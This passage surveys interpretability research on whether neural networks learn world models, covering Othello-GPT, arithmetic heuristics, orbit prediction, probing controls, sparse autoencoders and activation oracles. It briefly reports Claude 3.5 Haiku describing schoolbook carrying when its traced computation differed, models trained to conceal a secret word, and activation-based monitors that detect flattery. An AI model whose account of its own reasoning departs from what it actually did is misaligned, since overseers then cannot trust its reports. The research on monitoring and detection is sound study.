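For skills that involve keeping track of a situation, researchers usually ask whether the network has a "world model", a term they use loosely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a definition that experimenters can test. Let w be a state of the world and α(w) the data that the network receives about it. Let f₁ be the network's computation up to some layer, so that f₁(α(w)) is its activations there. The network contains a world model if there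 are simple functions φ and g such that, for every w,

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In a board game, w could be a game in progress, α(w) the list of moves so far, and φ(w) the position on the board. The function g is a probe that reads the position from the activations. Both functions must be simple, because a complicated enough g might compute the position on its own. In practice, the equation only needs to hold approximately.

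The definition adds conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute φ(w) directly from the input data, and *emergent* only if none could compute it from the network's output. It is *causal* if changing the world model changes some aspect of the output in a predictable way.

Accuracy is not one of the conditions for having a model. A program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it would be unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

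### A board that the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a person has to know the current colour of many discs, some of which may have changed several times.

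In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of the squares played, with no information about the rules, the colours or the layout of the board. On new games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They also trained a version on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This version's predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it had not simply memorised games.

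They then looked for the state of the board in the network's activations. Linear probes classifying each square as black, white or empty were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves that it predicted and legal ones that it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case with the edits, against 2.68 without them. The edits worked equally well for positions that can't arise in a legal game, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. This is particularly good evidence because those positions can't have appeared in training.

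The linear probes' failure depended on the categories the researchers had chosen. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were right on up to 99.6% of squares. This encoding makes sense because the rules are the same for both players, so the network can reuse the same calculations on every turn. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's encoded owner by adding a vector to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

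Othello-GPT meets the definition of a world model quite well. A linear function of the move list can give which squares are occupied but not the colours of the discs, so the network's representation of the colours is learned. Its representation of the board is also emergent, because different boards can allow the same legal moves, so the output doesn't determine the board. The editing experiments show that the representation is causal. It looks like the model a person would expect, with the discs labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reported that seven other language models trained on the game also learned the board's layout.

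The board doesn't explain everything the network does, though. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete, correct board. They suggested that the network has shortcuts for the end of the game, when few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves. But editing the board late in the game still changed the network's moves, reducing errors from 1.988 to 0.112 per case. So the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

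### Adding without carrying

People who add 47 and 38 on paper first add 7 and 8 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. They then add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. They could also find the sum from a rough estimate of its size and its last digit. The first number is between 45 and 49 and the second is between 35 and 39, so the sum is between 80 and 88. Its last digit is 5, because 7 plus 8 ends in 5. The only number in that range ending in 5 is 85. This method needs no carrying, because the estimate covers the tens and units together.

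In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that language models add by combining many rough facts of this kind, a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons in the MLPs respond to patterns in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit. For example, one neuron in Llama-3-8B is highly active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68.

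Suppose that four neurons respond to 47 + 38. With invented scores, they might affect five possible answers as follows:

| Pattern | 75 | 81 | 85 | 89 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum is from 70 to 89 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum is from 80 to 99 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum ends in 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

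The logit for the correct answer, 85, is 2 higher than for any other answer, although no single neuron identifies it. If a researcher disables the neuron for remainders, 85 still has the highest logit, but if she disables the one for the last digit, 81, 85 and 89 tie. Damage to one heuristic should therefore make the network less reliable without destroying its ability to add.

Nikankin and colleagues found roughly this when they studied four models with between 6 and 70 billion weights, mainly Llama-3-8B. In that model's later layers, about 200 neurons in each layer (1.5%) were enough to keep arithmetic working. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable pattern. When they disabled all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other problems. Disabling the neurons for several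 patterns that a particular problem fit reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons for patterns it didn't fit.

The model's mistakes also fit the account. On problems it got wrong, the neurons whose heuristics matched the problem gave the correct answer less total support than on problems it got right, even though there were slightly more of these neurons on average.

This evidence doesn't rule out that an earlier part of the network had already worked out the sum by some exact method, because later neurons that turn the sum into an output token could also respond to ranges and last digits. Nikankin and colleagues partly address this by showing that linear probes can't reliably find the answer before layer 16, where the important neurons begin. But the Othello example shows that a linear probe can miss information that the network has in another form. *Are Arithmetic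 Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) mentions a rival account in which the network adds using a geometric representation of numbers, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that there is still no unified explanation.

Even if the neurons do work as a bag of heuristics, those heuristics may be quite orderly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which did not match the process they had traced. It had presumably learned that description from people's explanations of addition.

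Two pathways that work for most pairs of numbers look more like a different general method than a patchwork. The distinction is partly a matter of degree, because it depends on how many parts there are and how many cases each one covers, but it can still matter for predicting errors. Somebody who forgets to carry in 47 + 38 will answer 75, but so will a system that slightly underestimates the size of the sum. A researcher can tell the two apart by also testing sums that need no carrying, such as 41 + 38. A forgotten carry can't cause a mistake there, but a poor estimate of size can still give 69 or 89 instead of 79.

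A patchwork can also be systematic across formats. Naganna and colleagues gave three small Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a compact set of neurons that was important in all three. When a model failed in one format, they copied in those neurons' activations from a successful run in another, which corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But the activations came from layers where the answer is already decodable, so copying them may just have supplied the answer. The shared neurons are better evidence, and suggest that the models have something like Davies's causal common factor across formats, even if they lack a single rule that covers all numbers.

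The definition of a world model is difficult to apply here. The sum is decodable from the later layers, but it is also the model's output, so it can't count as emergent. The last digit of each number isn't learned in the required sense, because Llama-3 receives every number in these problems as a single token, and the last digit is a simple function of that token. A record of whether the units add up to ten or more would be a better candidate, since it depends on both numbers and can't be determined from the answer alone. If probes found such a record and editing it changed the tens digit, that would be good evidence of carrying. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models may work differently if they receive numbers digit by digit, because the schoolbook method needs separate digits.

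### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the sun and each planet, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Either account can be used to predict where a planet will go next, but only Newton's can be used to calculate the force on it.

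Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions on new solar systems were extremely good, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in the true values a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.)

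The researchers tested what the network learned easily from a little further training, rather than probing its activations. A physicist who knows Newton's law can work out the force on a planet from a few examples. If the network tracked masses, distances and velocities as Newton's theory does, it should have quickly learned to predict the force. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the force poorly at the other points. They then trained it on forces in thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For one sample of systems, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. It found the correct law every time when it was given the predictions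 of a simple method that used the true masses and positions.

This is good evidence that the network had no reusable version of Newton's law, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had learned piecemeal heuristics instead. The five formulas suggest this too, but they describe the network after further training on a new task. A network could predict orbits by one coherent method that, like Kepler's, is of little use for predicting forces.

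Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) took up this possibility in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first found a fault in the original design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. The network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours, and it never fully learned this. New networks that were given the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training, predicted orbits more accurately.

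These networks represented different quantities depending on how much of the past they could use. When a network could use 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When it could use only two positions, the probes recovered the force at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. Liu and colleagues called the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted better over long stretches, so better predictions did not show that a network had found Newton's law.

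Neither result fully meets the definition of a world model, because Liu and colleagues reported only what probes could read and didn't edit the ellipse or the force to see whether the predictions changed. The Newtonian result has a further problem. For a short time step Δt, a planet's acceleration a is approximately

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

where r now stands for the planet's position. The network receives r(t) and r(t − Δt), and its task is to predict r(t + Δt). Any network that does this well therefore has the acceleration available by simple addition and subtraction, and for a planet of fixed mass the force is proportional to it. So a linear probe could find the direction of the force even in a network that made no use of Newton's law. The strength of the force is better evidence, since it isn't a linear function of the positions.

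The Keplerian network is probably the clearest example of a network with a different model from the one researchers were looking for. It shows that failing to find Newton's law in a network is not enough to conclude that it has only a collection of tricks. It doesn't show that the network of Vafa and colleagues was also Keplerian, because that network had a poor map of space.

### What a network can do with its model

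Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. They gave each possible board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a hundred examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one with no earlier training scored 0.708. The networks were also more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. The researchers inferred that the networks track the information needed to find legal moves rather than the board itself.

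This result is compatible with the probes that read 99.6% of squares correctly. A network may represent other things along with the board, such as the order of the moves, and may learn to attach a random label to any of them. Knowing the colour of each disc also doesn't help with random labels, because two boards that differ by one disc may have opposite labels. The earlier training helped a great deal on a more natural task, which was to say which colour had more discs. The network trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that started from scratch. So the network could apply what it had learned about the board to a new question, but it didn't base everything it learned afterwards on the board.

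Some philosophers think that mixtures like this are typical of trained networks. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis: networks often capture real regularities, but their competence tends to be spread over fragments, each reliable within limits. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, similarly argue that a model can have a compact mechanism for a general principle and still use cruder heuristics. Both views fit Othello-GPT. On either view, it is unwise to ask whether a network as a whole has rules or heuristics, since the answer may differ between two problems of the same kind.

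It is unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest models. The arithmetic studies used models that were small or are now old, and the networks for Othello and orbits learned nothing else. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three of the most capable general models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most answers were poor. These models can state Newton's law on request, so they may resemble Ryle's man who could recite a table of distances but not use it. But the prompt labelled the numbers only as "outcomes" and didn't mention force, so the models first had to recognise that the law was relevant. Repeating the test with the numbers labelled as forces would show whether the models failed to apply the law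 or just didn't think of it.

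## What decoding activations can show, and what a failure to decode can show

The first evidence that Othello-GPT tracks its board came from probes, as did much of the evidence about whole words in Llama and about ellipses in the networks that predict orbits. According to Barez and colleagues, probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain. A probing result may reveal a lot about a network or very little, depending on how much of the computation was done by the probe rather than the network.

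### When the probe does the computing

Consider a layer with two units that respond to English sentences. One unit, a, is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. The other unit, b, does the same for the verb. A sentence has an agreement error, as in "The cats sleeps", when exactly one of the two units is 1. This function of two bits is called exclusive-or.

A linear probe can't detect these errors. It would have to report an error whenever w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero, for some fixed numbers w₁, w₂ and c. To catch both kinds of error, it needs

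w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0

To pass both kinds of correct sentence, it needs

c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0

Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. No numbers satisfy both inequalities, so the best linear boundary gets only three of the four kinds of sentence right.

A probe with one hidden layer needs just two hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, a + b) and u₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

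The probe then computes u₁ − 2u₂, which is 1 for both kinds of error and 0 for both kinds of correct sentence. The layer itself records only two separate facts, which the probe compares but the network might never compare. The probe's perfect score therefore doesn't show that the layer encodes agreement errors.

Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so a probe for the disc's colour has to combine that with whose turn it is. The disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and Black is about to move, or if neither is true. This is probably why only the probes with a hidden layer could read discs as black or white.

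A linear probe can also do part of the computation itself. If the layer had a third unit that was 1 only when subject and verb were both plural, a linear probe could detect errors by adding a and b and subtracting twice the third unit, even if nothing in the network ever performed that sum. A linear probe's success shows that the property can be calculated as a weighted sum of the layer's activations. The network is then close to having computed the property, but may not have done so.

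### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes could learn this way. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, a language network from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might count as an adverb in every sentence. The labels follow no rule of English, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

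| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes identify parts of speech almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have done nearly as well by memorising. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a large probe scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on random labels.

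Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which greatly helps them guess its part of speech.

A probe can be highly selective and still supply the answer itself, because control tasks detect memorising much better than they detect computing. The probe for agreement errors has two hidden units, far too few to memorise random labels for a large vocabulary, so it would probably count as highly selective, but it makes the whole comparison between subject and verb.

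A good score on the control task may not be due entirely to the probe, either. Activations that clearly identify each word make any list of labels easier to learn, including a random one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% accuracy on random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech, although other tests in the same study had ranked it as the most selective. The study therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for learning random labels.

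Researchers still use control tasks, and they now fit them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states do so more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising how early a state came. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

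### The argument from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought it was a mistake to prefer weak probes at all. They took the purpose of probing to be measuring how much information activations hold about a property. If T is the property and R the activations, this quantity is the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

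where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations and can draw every possible inference from them. A real probe makes mistakes, so it overestimates the remaining uncertainty and underestimates the information. The best probe gives the closest estimate, however complicated it is. On this definition, there is no difference between activations encoding a property and a probe learning to predict it from them.

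The definition has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues proved. Processing data can't add information about anything else, a result known as the data-processing inequality. Since a network computes its activations from a sentence S,

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

We can very safely assume that no two sentences produce the same activations, since activations are long lists of real numbers. Someone could then in principle recover a sentence from its activations, so the activations hold as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, whether or not the network has been trained. We would therefore learn nothing about the network from a perfect probe, only something about English.

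Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should instead study how easily a property can be extracted, though they didn't offer a way to measure this. Their experiments illustrate why ease of extraction matters. They compared the activations of BERT, a widely used language model, with fixed lists of numbers that are the same for a word in every context. In theory, BERT's activations can't contain less information than these lists. But when they estimated the information about parts of speech, BERT scored higher in only five of eleven languages, because their probes had limited data to learn from.

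Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a suitable measure. They replaced the perfect reader with a limited class of predictors, V, such as all linear probes. The information in R about T that this class can use is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T | R) is the lowest average value of −log p(correct label) that any predictor in V achieves from the activations, and H_V(T) is the lowest it achieves without them. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain full information about the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decoding them creates usable information, even though it adds no information in the ordinary sense.

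In the agreement example, if all four kinds of sentence are equally common, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a sentence contains an error. The usable information is one bit for probes with a hidden layer but zero for linear probes, because the linear probe with the lowest average loss gives every sentence a probability of one half. If the next layer has a unit that is 1 when there is an error and 0 otherwise, linear probes on that layer can use the full bit. Usable information therefore reflects what the network computed between the two layers, even though the total information hasn't changed.

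*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. Activations that encode a property in a highly nonlinear way may hold a lot of information about it but little that is usable. Measuring usable information comes close to quantifying Kirsh's idea that information is more explicit the less computation it takes to use. The result depends on V, which the researcher has to choose. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, since a probe can easily look good on either measure alone.

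### Networks that have learned nothing

Another check is to probe an untrained network, whose weights are still random. If a probe reads a property from it just as well as from the trained network, training can't be what made the property decodable. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), a linear probe read one input bit from a late layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Even the exclusive-or of two bits may be linearly decodable from random units, since a large random layer will probably include some that respond mainly when both bits are 1. The Othello probes with a hidden layer pass this check, because they made far more errors on an untrained network than on the trained one.

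Researchers have also applied the check to sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to find what a network represents without anybody naming a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The directions d₁ to d_m, often tens of thousands of them, are the same for every input. The strengths z₁ to z_m change with the input, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any one input. Researchers ask a language model to describe the passages in which one direction is active, perhaps as "legal terms". They score the description by whether a model can use it to pick out the tokens where the direction is active.

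Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then scored how well automatically written descriptions of the autoencoders' directions matched the text that activated them. In many settings the trained and random models scored similarly, especially the larger ones. Scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each token new random numbers every time it occurred. So the descriptions often fit something real, but it may be a pattern in the text that even a random network preserves. In the later layers of the trained models, a typical direction responded to a wider variety of tokens than in the random copies, where it stayed tied to one token or a few.

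Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses.

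### Properties a network does not need

After training, a network's activations can also encode a property that doesn't help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any answer. Probes could still distinguish past from present tense in the activations for new sentences, with about 80% accuracy (chance was 50%). The probes were almost exactly as accurate on networks trained on sentences in mixed tenses.

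Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which were pretrained on other text. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, accuracy for tense fell to 60–63%, still above chance.

Recent models that take both images and text hold far more information in their activations than a given question requires. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three of these models yes-or-no questions about pictures of simple objects, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes could decode nearly everything about the scene from the activations, including the colours and number of objects that the question didn't mention. Some of this information was also present in the scores for possible next tokens. From enough of the highest scores, a probe could identify the sphere's material, although the model only had to answer yes or no.

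The colour of a background cube may still be useful to such a model, because a user might ask about the cube next and training has prepared the model for many questions. The tense experiment is cleaner because its networks had only one task, and tense was irrelevant to it. Even there, the probes show only that the information was present. Finding out whether a network uses a property requires an intervention, such as erasing the property from the activations and seeing whether the answers change.

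### Decoders that answer in words

Researchers now also train language models to read activations and describe them in ordinary English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, began with a copy of the model they wanted to read. They recorded an activation v from the original model and wrote a question for the copy, with a placeholder token where the activation should go. After the copy's second layer, they changed the running total h at the placeholder to

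h′ = h + |h| v / |v|

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors, so that the addition is always as large as what was already there. They trained the copy on about a million examples. It answered questions about the instructions a model had received, classified texts by answering yes or no, and predicted the tokens just before or after those from which the activations came.

Their most telling test used models that had each learned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The researchers recorded activations from prompts that didn't contain the word and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. This score is modest but rather good evidence, because neither the prompt nor the oracle's training revealed which word a particular model had learned to hint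 at.

Usually, however, a clever reader can infer the answer from the text. Suppose an oracle receives activations from a sentence about the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the fair of 1889, and is asked which city they concern. The oracle may work out roughly what the sentence was and answer "Paris" from its own knowledge, even if the original model never represented Paris. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call this text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. The agreement probe had the same problem, but it could supply only a single comparison, whereas an oracle can also supply facts and reasoning.

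Bauer and colleagues tried to discourage text inversion by changing the training questions. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked the oracle about the later part, giving it activations only from the earlier part. They chose questions that would be hard to answer from the earlier text alone. Their oracles were less vague and invented fewer details, but still invented them often. Asking the same question repeatedly helps identify answers that are more likely to be right. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% in cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed. Fewer than a fifth of cases reached that level of agreement, and even then an oracle could be making the same wrong guess each time.

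The same doubt applies to a model's reports on its own activations. In an earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, showed the model some examples, and asked it to sort more. The model succeeded, which looked like introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that simple classifiers did at least as well using only the embeddings of the words in the sentence. When they based the groups on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the larger group. They argue that evidence of introspection requires privileged access, meaning the answer must depend on information in the activations that nobody could get from the input alone. Decoders that answer in words should have to meet the same requirement.

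In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team finds translating activations into text increasingly tractable. The company already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful even if part of its answer comes from the tool rather than the activations, provided its warnings are usually right. Someone who wants to know what the model represents has to tell these two sources apart.

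### Properties that take up little room

When researchers fail to find a property in a network's activations, their method may have missed it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks with 32 binary inputs to report two properties of those inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1, which extends exclusive-or from two bits to four. After training, the networks reported both perfectly on new inputs.

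The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last layer before the output each property explained. Let φ be the activations for an input, with the average over all inputs subtracted, and let φ̂ be the best linear prediction of φ from the property alone. The share explained is

R² = 1 − (average of |φ − φ̂|²) / (average of |φ|²)

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the network's activations and the hard one only about 5%, although the network was equally good at both and each determined one of its two outputs.

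Many methods treat variation as a sign of importance, so they miss the hard property. For instance, researchers often simplify activations by keeping only the few directions with the most variation. With two directions, a network's answers about the easy property were still perfect, but its answers about the hard one were no better than chance until the researchers kept at least four.

Similarity analysis goes wrong in the same way. Neuroscientists and AI researchers use it to compare two systems by checking whether inputs that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. By this test, a network that computed both properties looked very similar to one that computed only the easy property, and very different from one that computed only the hard property. Two networks trained on the same hard property didn't look particularly similar either. Someone who relied on the analysis would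 probably conclude that the network that computed both properties ignored the hard one, even though it got that property right every time.

A linear probe for the hard property would have found it at once, because the network's own output is a weighted sum of these activations. The risk of missing a property is greatest with methods that look for whatever stands out, such as sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce the largest part of the activations. Korznikov and colleagues tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common.

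The bias towards easy properties isn't universal. Lampinen and colleagues found it in several kinds of network, but in some image networks shape accounted for more of the variation in activations than colour did, even though colour was easier to learn. The bias was also weaker when they trained a network on the hard property first.

### Two ways to compute an exclusive-or

The gap also reflects a difference between linear and nonlinear properties. A linear function can turn any natural encoding of a single input bit into any other, but an exclusive-or has several natural encodings that a linear function can't always convert between.

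| Subject | Verb | Network 1: at least one plural | Network 1: both plural | Network 2: only subject plural | Network 2: only verb plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plural | singular | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| singular | plural | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| plural | plural | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Network 1 subtracts its second unit from its first, and Network 2 adds its two units. Both catch every error. But at this layer, Network 1's activations are the same for both kinds of error, and Network 2's are the same for both kinds of correct sentence, so no function, however complicated, can convert either network's activations into the other's.

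A researcher who expected Network 1 to use Network 2's method might train a probe to detect sentences in which only the subject is plural. Even the strongest possible probe would fail, although Network 1 is perfectly competent. Similarly, failing to find a record of carrying in a network that adds would be evidence against its using the schoolbook method, but not against its ability to add.

Lampinen and colleagues also note that these differences make it hard to search for everything at once. When they counted the variation due to every pattern of the four relevant inputs, and trained the network on the hard property first, the gap between the two properties disappeared. But they had to know in advance which inputs mattered and list all their patterns, which is rarely possible for a large language model and even less so for a brain.

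### Computing with encrypted numbers

Cryptography provides the most extreme case. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can calculate with encrypted data without ever decrypting it. One scheme, which Marten van Dijk and his colleagues published in 2010, hides a single bit m in a large whole number:

c = pq + 2r + m

The secret key p is an odd number, and q and r are random numbers chosen afresh for each encryption, with r small. Anyone who knows p can recover the bit by dividing c by p and checking whether the remainder is odd. Adding two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of the exclusive-or of their bits, and multiplying them gives an encryption of 1 only if both bits are 1.

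With a key of 1,001, far too small to be secure, 7,014 and 4,015 can both stand for 1. Their sum is 11,029, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 1,001. Since 18 is even, the hidden result is 0, the exclusive-or of 1 and 1. The computer that added the numbers didn't need the key or the bits. With larger numbers and further refinements, it could carry out any calculation built from these two operations.

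Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that a system can compute systematically with properties that no simple probe could read from its internal states. This shows that such a system is possible, not that trained networks encrypt anything. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and ordinary training has no obvious reward for hiding information. Separately trained networks also often develop similar representations, perhaps because the same practical constraints push them towards simple ones. When a probe fails on a language model, the cause is therefore much more likely to be something more ordinary than encryption.

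### What a success or a failure licenses

If a linear probe beats suitable controls and does much better on the trained network than on an untrained one, researchers can conclude that training has put the property in a form that a single weighted sum can extract. This makes the property explicit in a fairly strong sense, but it doesn't show that the network computes that sum. Success with a more powerful probe supports only the weaker conclusion that the activations contain enough information for a probe that powerful to work the property out. When the probe is a language model, this may be true of almost any property that follows from the input. Its success is more informative if the answer isn't in the input and the probe couldn't have known it already, as with the secret words.

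How much a failure to decode shows depends on what the network does next with the activations. After its last layer, a language model calculates each token's score as a weighted sum of the activations, so the difference between two tokens' scores, the logit margin, is also a weighted sum. If no linear probe can separate the plural sentences from the singular ones at that point, no logit margin can either, so the failure is a strong negative result. At an earlier layer, an MLP may come next. Like a probe with a hidden layer, an MLP can compute an exclusive-or, so a linear probe's failure there is weak evidence about what the network can use.

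A stronger probe's failure rules out more encodings, but only if the probe had enough data and was applied to the right activations. Bauer and colleagues found two failures that missing information did not cause. In one test, an oracle classified whether a model was flattering its user, and it was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "no". The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" still ranked a flattering case above an honest one 83% of the time. In another test, an oracle explained why a model was about to change its mind. Its average score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens instead of only the last one.

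Researchers can make a failure to decode more informative by first testing their method on a network known to have the property. For example, they could train a copy of the model to report agreement errors and check that the method finds those errors in the copy's activations. If the method finds them in the copy but not at any layer or position in the original, the original probably doesn't encode them in the same way. It might still encode them in another way, as Network 1 and Network 2 do, or work them out only when a question requires them.

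## What changing a network's internal states can show

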